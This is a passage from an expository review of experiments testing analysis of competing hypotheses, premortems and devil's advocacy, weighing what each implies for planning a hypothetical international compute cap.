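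### What the analysts did with the method

The analysts also wrote out their reasoning, which Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) coded in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. The two articles describe the same 50 people, so they count as one experiment.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all twelve items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
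| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on a few items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some groups are smaller than 25 because Dhami and colleagues could not judge every analyst's notes on every point. ACH made people more thorough in the steps it prescribes, but it also seems to have drawn their attention away from the population shares, which are not part of the method. This hurt their performance on this task, as the Acanda example shows.

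Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as their training prescribed, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Departing from the rule was sensible, but it means the trial measured what happens when an organisation teaches ACH and tells people to use it. That is what a manager needs to know, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if everyone followed the method as taught.

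The notes also cast doubt on whether the untrained analysts had the confirmation bias that ACH is supposed to correct. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, or give more weight to, evidence that supports a favoured answer. Of the 20 untrained analysts whose method of combining evidence was clear, 16 used both consistent and inconsistent evidence and only 4 used consistent evidence alone. Fourteen of the 25 untrained analysts had drawn an ACH-style table without being prompted. The experiment therefore compared ACH with the habits of fairly systematic trainees, and both groups may already have had some of the benefit of a table.

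The ACH analysts rated evidence less consistently than the untrained analysts, although practitioners often defend structured techniques as a way to make reasoning orderly. Only 1 of the 25 ACH analysts applied the rating scale in the same way to all the evidence, compared with 4 of the 9 untrained analysts who had a scale that Dhami and colleagues could check. Across both groups, analysts who rated evidence consistently chose the right tribe more often (4 of 5, compared with 9 of 29), but five people are too few to show much. The five-point scale also blurred distinctions, and 20 of the ACH analysts ended with at least two tribes tied.

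### Making probabilities coherent and averaging them

Intelligence professionals often answer criticism of ACH by saying that they can't just do nothing. Mandel and colleagues tested an alternative that is applied to the probabilities after the analysts have finished their work, so it doesn't require them to change how they think.

The first step makes each analyst's probabilities coherent by finding the closest set of numbers that sums to 1. If an analyst gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2, the procedure subtracts 0.05 from each and returns 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. This step cut the average error of all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15 and almost eliminated the difference between the ACH group and the others. Dividing each number by the total, which anyone can do by hand, would have cut the error slightly more, to 0.13.

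The second step averages the coherent probabilities across people. With all 50 analysts, the error fell to 0.09, 61 per cent below the starting figure. Most of the reduction came from the first few people, and averaging more than three brought no reliable further gain. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent didn't help.

Mandel and colleagues themselves add a caution about the 61 per cent figure. When they put randomly generated probabilities through the same procedure, averaging reduced the error to a similar degree. Random answers that sum to 1 average out at about 25 per cent for each tribe, which was reasonably accurate in this task because the correct probabilities were fairly evenly spread. It would have been far off if the correct probability for one tribe had been 0.95. Much of the gain therefore came from cancelling out extreme numbers, which required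 no knowledge of the problem.

But the analysts' average was still more accurate than the random one. The analysts' averages also ranked the tribes more accurately as the groups grew, while the random averages did not, so the analysts had some knowledge to pool. The trial used one problem with one set of correct probabilities, so it cannot show how large the gain would be on other problems.

### Overlapping and unreliable evidence

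*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a procedure based on Bayes' rule, using evidence that included correlated items. Neither method improved people's accuracy or helped them handle the correlated items, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Making the probabilities coherent and averaging them greatly improved accuracy, as before.

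The failure of the Bayesian procedure suggests that replacing ACH's faulty scoring with Bayes' rule, the obvious fix, is not enough if people supply poor numbers. People who used ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. Averages of their judgments were also less accurate after they used ACH than before, and the gap widened as more people were included in the average.

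Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vague evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* to address the possible objection that real analysts do not receive exact percentages. They recruited 227 Canadian university graduates online and asked them to play analysts at a law enforcement agency. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check that called one of these "likely" or "highly likely", plus the claims of two informants. Each informant had a grade for reliability and credibility on a scale that NATO uses, from a completely reliable source to one whose reliability nobody can judge.

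Such cases have no correct answer, so the researchers tested coherence. Before seeing any case, each participant had put a number on every verbal phrase and grade, and the researchers could use Bayes' rule to work out what those numbers implied. Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 0.75 and gives the weakest kind of informant a 0.55 chance of being right and the best kind 0.95. The background check says the suspect is likely a street artist, an informant of the weakest kind agrees, and one of the best kind says he is a gang member.

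odds of street artist = (0.75 / 0.25) × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.19

That is a probability of about 0.16 that he is a street artist and 0.84 that he is a gang member.

ACH gave no advantage on any test. Participants in both groups moved too little from even odds. Their answers, corrected for totals that did not sum to 1, were on average 0.13 away from 0.5, but should have been 0.33 away based on their own numbers. The probabilities of the two options summed to more than 1 with or without ACH. The cases came in pairs that were identical except that the two options were swapped, so a consistent person would give matching answers. The average mismatch was 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance.

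Karvetski and Mandel also looked at how ACH users rated uninformative evidence, such as a claim they thought had an even chance of being true. Such evidence should have counted equally for both hypotheses, but users rated it as favouring the one the informant named, giving it about 30 per cent of the weight of a claim from a perfectly reliable source. Several uninformative reports could therefore offset one good one. The researchers did not collect these ratings from the other group, so the mistake may have been as common without ACH.

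In about a quarter of the cases in this experiment, participants recommended the option they had just rated less probable, which suggests that many weren't paying close attention. Inattention makes it harder to see the effect of any method. The ACH group also had to state probabilities "given the final inconsistency scores", which pushed them to rely on the weakest part of the technique.

### Tests of confirmation bias

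Older studies mostly tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, not whether it makes people more accurate. The exception is the earliest, a January 2000 paper for the Joint Military Intelligence College in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) reported that he had found a significant advantage for the method, but *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes his results as mixed, since ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

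Cheikes and colleagues ran the next test themselves and published it in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author. It used the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*, which has never been conclusively explained. Twenty-four employees of a research corporation received 60 items of evidence by email in four rounds and divided 100 points among three explanations after each round. The early rounds favoured two of the explanations, while the evidence as a whole favoured the third. Half the participants rated each item in an ACH table as they went along, and the rest filled in the table only at the end.

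The researchers measured confirmation bias as the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation after one round and how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it. ACH made no difference among the 12 people who had worked in intelligence. Among the 12 who had not, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. This large difference comes from comparing seven people with five, and the researchers had not recruited participants with this split in mind. They also treated nine correlations from the same few people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

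ACH didn't make people more willing to abandon the explanation they first favoured, but it changed how they misread evidence that had no bearing on an explanation. People without ACH usually mistook such evidence for support (61 of 78 errors), while ACH users did so in only about half of their errors (53 of 101) and otherwise mistook it for evidence against. The tendency to see support did not depend on which explanation people preferred, so it was not confirmation bias as the researchers defined it, though reducing it may still be a benefit.

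A few other small studies found little evidence that ACH helps. Dhami and colleagues describe one in which all nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias remained in every group and was stronger in those whose members began with similar beliefs. Because the study had no comparison group working without ACH, it is better evidence about how to choose group members than about whether ACH works.

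More recent tests are larger but no more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith on the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. She adapted her scenario from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The method had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced participants. The possibility that a source was lying had the most influence on their judgments of credibility.

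*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 191 law students, who received either an explanation of ACH or general information about biases. The students then read about a case with one main suspect and chose six questions to ask from a list of 24. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and both gave more weight to the evidence in his favour. Because neither group showed confirmation bias, the experiment provides little evidence about whether ACH would help people who have it. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table, which shows how hard the method is to teach.

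The table's layout may be part of the difficulty. In another experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university judged cases with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Some saw the usual ACH table with hypotheses across the top, some saw the same table turned on its side, and some read a paragraph about each hypothesis. In one case, the supporting evidence alone favoured a different answer from the opposing evidence. Most people who read the usual table or the paragraphs chose the answer that fitted the supporting evidence alone, while most who read the sideways table did not. This is possibly because people can read straight across a row, taking in all the evidence about one hypothesis before moving to the next. The participants were mostly women of about 20 with no analytic training, and nobody has shown that the finding holds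 for professionals or for longer tables.

The same research team gave four such cases to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, all in the standard ACH layout. Two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, about 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone, and about 15 per cent relied on opposing evidence alone, as ACH prescribes. When the credibility of the evidence changed, nearly all of the balanced group changed their answers appropriately, but only a third of those who counted opposing evidence did. That group had nine members, so the exact share means little. There is better support for the broader finding that most analysts already do something more sensible than the ACH rule, since both this sample and the British one suggest it.

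### A more flexible procedure

If following a fixed order of steps hinders reasoning, a looser tool might work better. A team funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm built one, a web application called TRACE, and compared it with unaided reasoning and with a technique that required a set sequence of steps. The team scored the quality of written reasoning by American graduates recruited online, and TRACE users scored higher than either other group.

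This is one of the few favourable results for any structured tool, but it is not evidence for ACH. The rival technique had no table and let people use supporting evidence in their rankings, so it lacked ACH's most distinctive features. The developers were also testing their own product, and people can reason well in writing and still give a wrong probability. Heuer would have considered the measure fair, since he argued in 2009, as practitioners do, that the quality of analysis is a better test of these techniques than accuracy.

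### The dispute over the evidence

In 2017, Stephen Coulthart reviewed the research on twelve structured techniques and judged ACH effective, with "a highly credible evidence base". His dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, also covers twelve techniques, draws on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, and finds moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. It includes an experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence.

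Mandel and colleagues reject Coulthart's conclusion about ACH. The experiments available to Coulthart were small, several had no suitable comparison group, and almost none measured the accuracy of probabilities. The results also conflicted. In the USS *Iowa* experiment, for example, ACH made no difference to participants with intelligence experience. Mandel and colleagues mention an unpublished 2014 study in which participants who did not use ACH were the most accurate, but they do not rely on it because its write-up gave too little detail.

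Their objections are sound, and experiments since 2017 have strengthened them. But the two sides agree more about how ACH works than about whether it works. Coulthart's review and his own experiment both suggested that weighing evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. This supports ACH's requirement that people rate every item of evidence, but counts against its rule of ranking hypotheses by how much evidence is inconsistent with them. The fifty-analyst trial supports the same conclusion.

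*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by John Wilcox and David Mandel, covers seven articles on six experiments. Wilcox and Mandel conclude that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgment and may harm it, although parts of it might help. They advise intelligence organisations against making ACH or training in it compulsory.

Mandel co-authored this review and three of the larger experiments, which raises the question of how much of the case rests on one research group. The independent studies ease this concern. Cheikes and colleagues, Whitesmith, and Maegherman and colleagues used different problems and participants, and none found a benefit for experienced analysts. There is less evidence that ACH does harm. ACH users were less coherent in one experiment and slightly less consistent in another, but their accuracy was never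 reliably worse than that of people who did not use it.

Brief training in Bayesian reasoning may improve coherence more than analysis of competing hypotheses does. Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier study in which Mandel asked intelligence analysts for the probabilities of two options and then asked them to choose one. Only 53 per cent chose the more likely option every time, but 83 per cent did after a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning with tree diagrams. The study tested the same people immediately before and after the lesson, so it cannot show whether the gain lasted or how much of it came from practice.

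### How far the results reach

Defenders of ACH can fairly say that intelligence work is murkier than the four-tribe task. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. This reply is strong for the scoring rule, which does not become sounder when the evidence gets worse, but weaker for the steps before scoring. The briefing about Zuma named all four tribes, and every untrained analyst listed them, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of neglected hypotheses.

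The little evidence on this point is discouraging but weak. Dhami and colleagues describe two studies, with 27 junior engineers in total, that counted how many hypotheses people produced. ACH users did not consistently do better than people using two other techniques. Neither technique was designed for testing hypotheses, and some people in the comparison groups may have already known ACH.

The untested steps, coming up with hypotheses and gathering evidence, matter most for a speculative proposal. Planners of the compute cap would have to do both themselves, whereas the experiments measured what people do once they have the hypotheses and evidence. The tests also lasted a few hours at most, while a group working on a treaty might return to its table for months and argue over each entry.

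The finding about probabilities that sum to more than 1 carries over more easily, since the sum can be checked without knowing the outcome. If five planners each assign probabilities to four possible outcomes for the compute cap, most of their totals will probably exceed 1, and correcting them takes a minute. Averaging the five sets will also cancel some of the noise, but not a mistake that all five share.

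## Experiments on premortems

A premortem has no scoring rule, so the faults that weaken ACH don't affect it. Its supporters usually rely on a single claim, that people who imagine an event has already happened do 30 per cent better, but accounts differ on what they do better.

### Where the 30 per cent comes from

*Back to the future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. *The premortem*, a short review by Collins, points out that the study did not assess the quality of those reasons and calls the academic literature on the technique thin.

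The only research Klein cites in his 2007 article is a paper by Mitchell and her colleagues. He says they found that imagining an event had already happened made people 30 per cent better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". However, they counted the reasons people gave and did not check whether those reasons were correct.

Some later writers went further. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the claim nearly in Klein's words and cites both him and the 1989 paper. The Uncertainty Project's *Pre-Mortem*, a guide for managers, describes the gain as more accurate forecasting. A health study, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, says the 1989 research "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%", which treats a count of reasons as a measure of forecasting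 skill. A management textbook hosted by the City University of New York credits the gain to just imagining what could go wrong, which omits the condition that produced it. An Atlantic Council memo on premortems in government (2017) is more careful and mentions only that plausible reasons come more easily.

A longer list of reasons a plan might fail is not necessarily a better one. People tend to write down the obvious reasons first, so the extra ones are probably less likely to be why the plan fails.

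### What happens to confidence

In an early test of the premortem itself, *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic and divided them among five conditions. Some students imagined that the plan had failed and explained why. Others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or critiqued the plan. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan most, about twice as much as either kind of list did. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

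Veinott and colleagues credit two features of the exercise, the certainty of failure and the focus on reasons for it. The students who listed only cons also focused on faults, so the comparison with them suggests that certainty has a separate effect.

The rise in confidence at the end is harder to interpret. Planners who find a problem and fix it ought to feel better about the plan. But the students never saw the plan carried out, so nobody learned whether their solutions were good or whether their first ratings had been too high. According to an article in McKinsey Quarterly, premortems reduce overconfidence more than other methods do. But Veinott and colleagues measured only confidence, and they would have needed to know how likely the plan was to succeed to measure overconfidence.

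Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, tested whether imagining any definite outcome has the same effect. They asked 53 students to judge a plan that gave everyone at a university five days to change an email password after a security scare. The premortem group assumed that the plan had failed completely, another group assumed that it had succeeded completely, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two, a large effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. Imagining success made no reliable difference compared with the unrelated task.

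None of the three groups received new information about the plan, so the fall in confidence came from the instruction to imagine failure. The premortem may have brought out doubts the students already had, which is its purpose, but confidence ratings can't show whether those doubts were sound.

In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in groups, and confidence did not differ reliably between the two conditions. Keysor and colleagues take this as a sign that working in groups did no harm. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

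### Better lists and better plans

The case for the premortem is stronger when studies measure the risks people find. Collins describes an experiment, published in 2016, in which Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan and recommend changes to it. The plan came from a real case in which engineers took a torpedo that exploded only on contact and added a fuse to set it off near its target.

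A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored every risk for creativity and plausibility and every recommended change for creativity and usefulness. An item had to score above 70 on both scales to count as "quality". The panel also looked for "black swans", hard-to-predict, potentially catastrophic risks that people had missed in the historical case. The premortem teams found more quality risks and more black swans, and proposed more effective changes. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the same research, reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests.

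The search for black swans is the closest any of these experiments comes to checking people's reasons against what happened, which the 1989 study did not attempt. But it is only one case, and 101 people in teams of that size make between 17 and 25 teams, so there were only about ten teams for each technique.

The two procedures that Gallop and Bischoff compared probably differed in more than the assumption of failure. In Klein's version of the premortem, people write down their reasons alone before anyone speaks, whereas brainstorming usually takes place aloud. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed produced fewer unique ideas than individuals did. Some of the premortem's advantage may therefore come from writing alone first, and a team could do that without assuming that its plan had failed.

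In another test, people carried out the plans they had evaluated. *Premortem light* describes a field course in which teams of US Army cadets (48 cadets in this first report, 52 in a later one) worked on six timed challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and the course took no longer overall.

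This is evidence about results, not just opinions, but the setting suited the technique unusually well. The cadets controlled their plan, could change it at once and soon saw whether it worked. Drafters of a compute cap would have to negotiate every change with other governments and then wait years to see its effect.

The same line of research compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise, in which people consider the worst that could happen. In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. In the next, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, alone or in groups. The premortem produced more reasons than the worst-case exercise, and groups thought of more solutions than individuals did.

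Premortems thus produced more reasons in some comparisons but not in others. Their advantage with the unfamiliar plan is mildly encouraging because that plan is more like a speculative proposal, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. In both, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a group with enough time might gain more from using both than from choosing one.

### Blaming things outside one's control

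*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the largest set of studies, with 2,345 people recruited online. In the three preregistered studies, participants predicted the basketball playoffs (937 people), predicted fantasy football results (708) or set themselves a health goal (615). The fourth study was a pilot with anagrams (85). After making a prediction or setting a goal, the premortem group imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, other participants imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Participants also had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

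The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. People who explained an imagined failure were also more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. They did no more than the other groups to improve their results.

Blaming luck for a wrong prediction is sometimes reasonable. A basketball fan, for example, has no control over the playoffs. But if luck helps explain wrong predictions, it should also help explain right ones, and people gave it less weight when they imagined success than when they imagined failure. This difference strengthens the researchers' argument.

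The drafters of the compute cap could easily fall into the same habit. "A new government refused to let the inspectors in" is more comfortable to write than "We set the reporting threshold so high that most of the clusters escaped it", but the second points to a clause that the drafters can rewrite before anyone signs. The UFMCS version of the premortem might correct for this by giving every cause an owner, but none of these experiments tried that step.

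Klein could fairly object that he designed the premortem for a team with a plan to strengthen, whereas the participants in these studies worked alone on personal predictions and goals. He had already complained about the misuse of premortems on Wall Street in an unpublished 2019 manuscript with two co-authors. The difference in setting may also explain why the cadets' results improved while the online participants did not act. The blame-shifting could still occur in teams, whose members share a reason to avoid blaming one another. Gandhi and colleagues published a later version in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2022, but apparently no full journal article has followed, so the finding deserves somewhat less weight than its number of participants would otherwise justify.

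### Lower confidence and better calibration

Several of these experiments treat a fall in confidence as a success, although it helps only people who were too confident to begin with. Suppose a planner gives the same probability, *p*, to a set of events, and a fraction *f* of them happen. Her average Brier score is:

average Brier score = (p − f)² + f × (1 − f)

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. The second depends only on the events, so a change in her confidence can't affect it. Suppose two planners forecast whether states will meet the deadlines in a series of agreements. One is overconfident and the other is too cautious, and a premortem lowers all their forecasts by 15 percentage points.

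| | Overconfident planner | Cautious planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of deadlines met | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Forecast before the premortem | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Forecast after the premortem | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Calibration gap before | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Calibration gap after | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average Brier score before | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Average Brier score after | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The premortem makes the first planner more accurate and the second less accurate, and their average worsens slightly, from 0.21 to 0.22. A researcher who measured only confidence would have recorded the same 15-point effect for both.

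A better prompt would lower confidence only where it was too high. Daniel Walters and three colleagues looked for such a prompt in three studies, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence*. They thought people are overconfident because they neglect the information they lack. In the first study, participants answered ten general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence and gave reasons for it. Their average confidence was 67 per cent and they got 62 per cent right. Those who paid more attention to missing information were better calibrated and no less accurate. One question asked whether a Subway meatball sandwich or a McDonald's Quarter Pounder with cheese has more calories, and a participant might realise that she didn't know how many meatballs the sandwich contains.

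In the second study, one group listed two missing pieces of information that would have helped them answer each question. Another listed two reasons why an answer they had rejected could be right, and a third got no prompt. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 24 percentage points in the group with no prompt, 18 in the group that considered another answer and 16 in the group that considered missing information.

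The two-point gap between the prompts is small. The third study gives a better reason to prefer the question about unknowns. Listing unknowns lowered confidence only in topics where people were overconfident and left it unchanged in topics where people tend to be underconfident, while considering another answer lowered confidence about equally in both. If a prompt corrected the overconfident planner in the table and left the cautious one unchanged, their combined average Brier score would fall to about 0.19.

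Walters and his colleagues did not test a premortem. Considering a rejected answer is similar in that it asks people why they might be wrong, but it doesn't tell them that they are. The questions also had known answers, and people could often tell whether they were missing much information. Everyone is missing a great deal of information about the compute cap, so a planner who lists what she doesn't know about future chips, future governments and hidden clusters may lower every forecast, including the ones she has good grounds for.

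### A list of causes without their probabilities

A list of failure causes is still useful for a policy without precedent. There are no failed compute caps to study, so planners have to imagine how one might fail, and a premortem lets them do so in an hour or less. They can then revise the plan to address any weaknesses they find. Klein adds that the exercise makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble.

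A premortem's list of reasons for failure will be only as good as the group's knowledge. *Tackling upcoming projects*, an experiment on a related exercise in which teams discuss a future event, raises the possibility that people struggle to imagine obstacles when a project is entirely unknown to them. Gallop and Bischoff's engineers and managers had years of experience relevant to the torpedo. Nobody has comparable experience of running a compute cap, though people who have inspected nuclear sites or managed data centres know parts of the problem.

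What the list cannot supply is the probability of failure, because the leader begins by announcing that the plan has failed. The group can at best judge how likely each cause would be if the cap did fail. Getting from there to a risk takes another number:

probability that the cap fails because inspectors lose access = probability that the cap fails × probability that lost access is the cause, given that it fails

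Suppose the group thinks lost access would explain 40 per cent of failures. The chance that the cap fails because of lost access is then 4 per cent if its overall chance of failing is 10 per cent, and 28 per cent if its overall chance is 70 per cent. The premortem is compatible with both. For an ordinary construction project, planners could look up how often similar projects fail, but for the compute cap they would have to estimate the probability of failure some other way.

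The number of causes listed in a premortem doesn't show how likely a plan is to fail. Ten causes with a probability of 0.01 each add up to a risk of at most 0.1, while a single cause could have a probability of 0.5. People who list many causes may therefore overestimate the risk, which could partly explain why confidence fell in the experiments.

The Uncertainty Project offers a remedy, an optional step in which the group assigns probabilities to the failures it has listed. It would also help if each member privately wrote down a probability of failure before and after the exercise. The group could then see how much the premortem had changed its members' estimates and ask which of the listed causes justified the change.

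Another adjustment is to make the exercise two-sided. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt for language models that starts from a consensus forecast that has turned out badly wrong. The model explains how the forecast could have been too high, and then how it could have been too low. None of the experiments on people described here tried this version, but it is easy to adapt. The planners of the compute cap would explain why a state they had counted on refused to join, and then why a state they had expected to refuse signed in the first year.

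## Experiments on devil's advocates and red teams

In a premortem, planners criticise their own plan. With devil's advocates and red teams, somebody else criticises it, so researchers can test whether it matters who the critic is. They have done this for single critics but hardly at all for red teams. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned an independent red team to some planners but not others and then compared their plans.

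The case for red teams rests on other kinds of evidence. In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026) uses doctrine, historical cases and interviews with military experts to argue that the US Army should place trained red-team members in its divisions, brigades and battalions. A University at Albany guide to red teaming rates one of its recommended practices as having "anecdotal evidence but no empirical validation". The best-known example in intelligence, the 1976 Team B exercise on Soviet forces, is a single case with no comparison group.

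Most controlled experiments test smaller versions of a red team, in which one person criticises a plan or two sides argue for opposed plans. Judging whether a red team would improve the compute cap requires extrapolating from these experiments.

### Critics, opposed plans and consensus

Researchers in business strategy have compared four ways for a group to settle on a plan:

- **Expert advice:** a specialist recommends a plan and the group works from it.
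- **Devil's advocacy:** a critic attacks the plan and need not offer another.
- **Opposed plans,** which researchers call dialectical inquiry: one side presents a plan, and the other presents a rival plan built on different assumptions.
- **Consensus:** members talk until they reach a plan that all of them can accept.

Some early tests bore little resemblance to a real argument. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received an expert's advice, a critique or opposing plans, in writing or on videotape, and then proposed strategies for a company. They could not reply to the critic. Other experiments had people predict a quantity from several imperfect clues. Schweiger warned that findings from this task were equivocal and might depend on the order in which people saw the material. He also doubted that researchers had reproduced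 the methods properly.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of experiments on devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who had faced a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who had not. The experiments usually compared devil's advocacy with expert advice alone, which is a weak baseline because a group that hears one recommendation and no objection has little to work with. For the compute cap, that baseline would be like sending officials a ministry's memo and asking whether they agree.

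Consensus groups are a harder comparison because they also discuss the plan. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using a devil's advocate or opposed plans made better recommendations than consensus groups, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to accept the group's decision. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison over time with fast-rising middle managers. The devil's advocate and opposed-plan groups also made better decisions in this study, and their members rethought their own assumptions more but accepted the outcome less. Practice with any of the three formats improved decisions and members' reactions and shortened the meetings.

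Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, tested whether meetings improved on what members could do alone. Groups that used a critic or opposing plans produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

Business cases have no known correct answer, so a "better" plan in these studies is one that someone rated more highly. Raters may well prefer a plan that deals with objections, whether or not it would have worked.

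It is less clear whether a critic or a rival plan is better. The middle managers did equally well with either. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more options and chose better than groups with rival plans or expert advice. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, an experiment with 25 groups by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found that the critic brought out better assumptions but the groups took longer to finish their plans.

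The loss of acceptance matters if the same people must carry out the decision. Half-convinced officials may defend the compute cap weakly in negotiations. But some of their reluctance may be justified, since they have just heard what is wrong with the plan. The experiments cannot distinguish justified reluctance from harmful reluctance because the groups never had to carry out their decisions.

A 2023 review of three techniques taught to intelligence analysts found empirical support for devil's advocacy and brainstorming but none for ACH. The review's case for devil's advocacy draws on the same line of management research, so it is not independent confirmation. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* also reports that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis.

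### Whether the critic means it

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that pretended disagreement could replace real disagreement. She describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, which she began in 1998, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed an injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing among eight ranges, the lowest "$1 to $75,000" and the highest more than $525,000. Everyone's initial choice was below $150,000.

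Each participant learned that two others agreed with her. Depending on the condition, the remaining person also agreed, sincerely favoured a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The messages were preprogrammed, so the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the low award they already favoured. Appointing a critic may therefore make a group more certain of its view, perhaps because members feel they have tested it by answering the critic.

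Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then asked whether a devil's advocate would do better if the group knew she believed her own arguments. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while the experimenters' accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

| Dissenter | Her real view, as the group understood it | Had the experimenter asked her to dissent? | More solutions afterwards? |
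|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere dissenter | Agreed with her arguments | No | Yes |
| Devil's advocate | Agreed with her arguments | Yes | No |
| Devil's advocate | Disagreed with her arguments | Yes | No |
| Devil's advocate | Unknown | Yes | No |

The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate who believed her script held the same view and used the same words, and the group knew the advocate believed what she was saying. Asking her to play the part was still enough to remove the benefit of dissent. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. No reply will change the mind of a person who is playing a part, so the group has less reason to think hard about how to reply.

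The script makes this good evidence about sincerity, but it also removes some ordinary differences between critics. Assigned critics often argue worse than sincere ones. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to defend points they did not believe and fell back on superficial objections. The role can also be unpleasant, and people who take it on often apologise, according to Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* However, real dissenters can be rude or repetitive, unlike the scripted one.

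Nemeth's results and Schwenk's seem to conflict because they measured different things. The management studies evaluated the decision or plan that people produced after a critique, while Nemeth recorded the ideas people came up with on their own after the discussion. An assigned critic might therefore help people fix a particular fault without making them more inventive. The planners of the compute cap would want both, but an advocate who only spots that the reporting threshold is too high has still been useful.

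### What real disagreement changes

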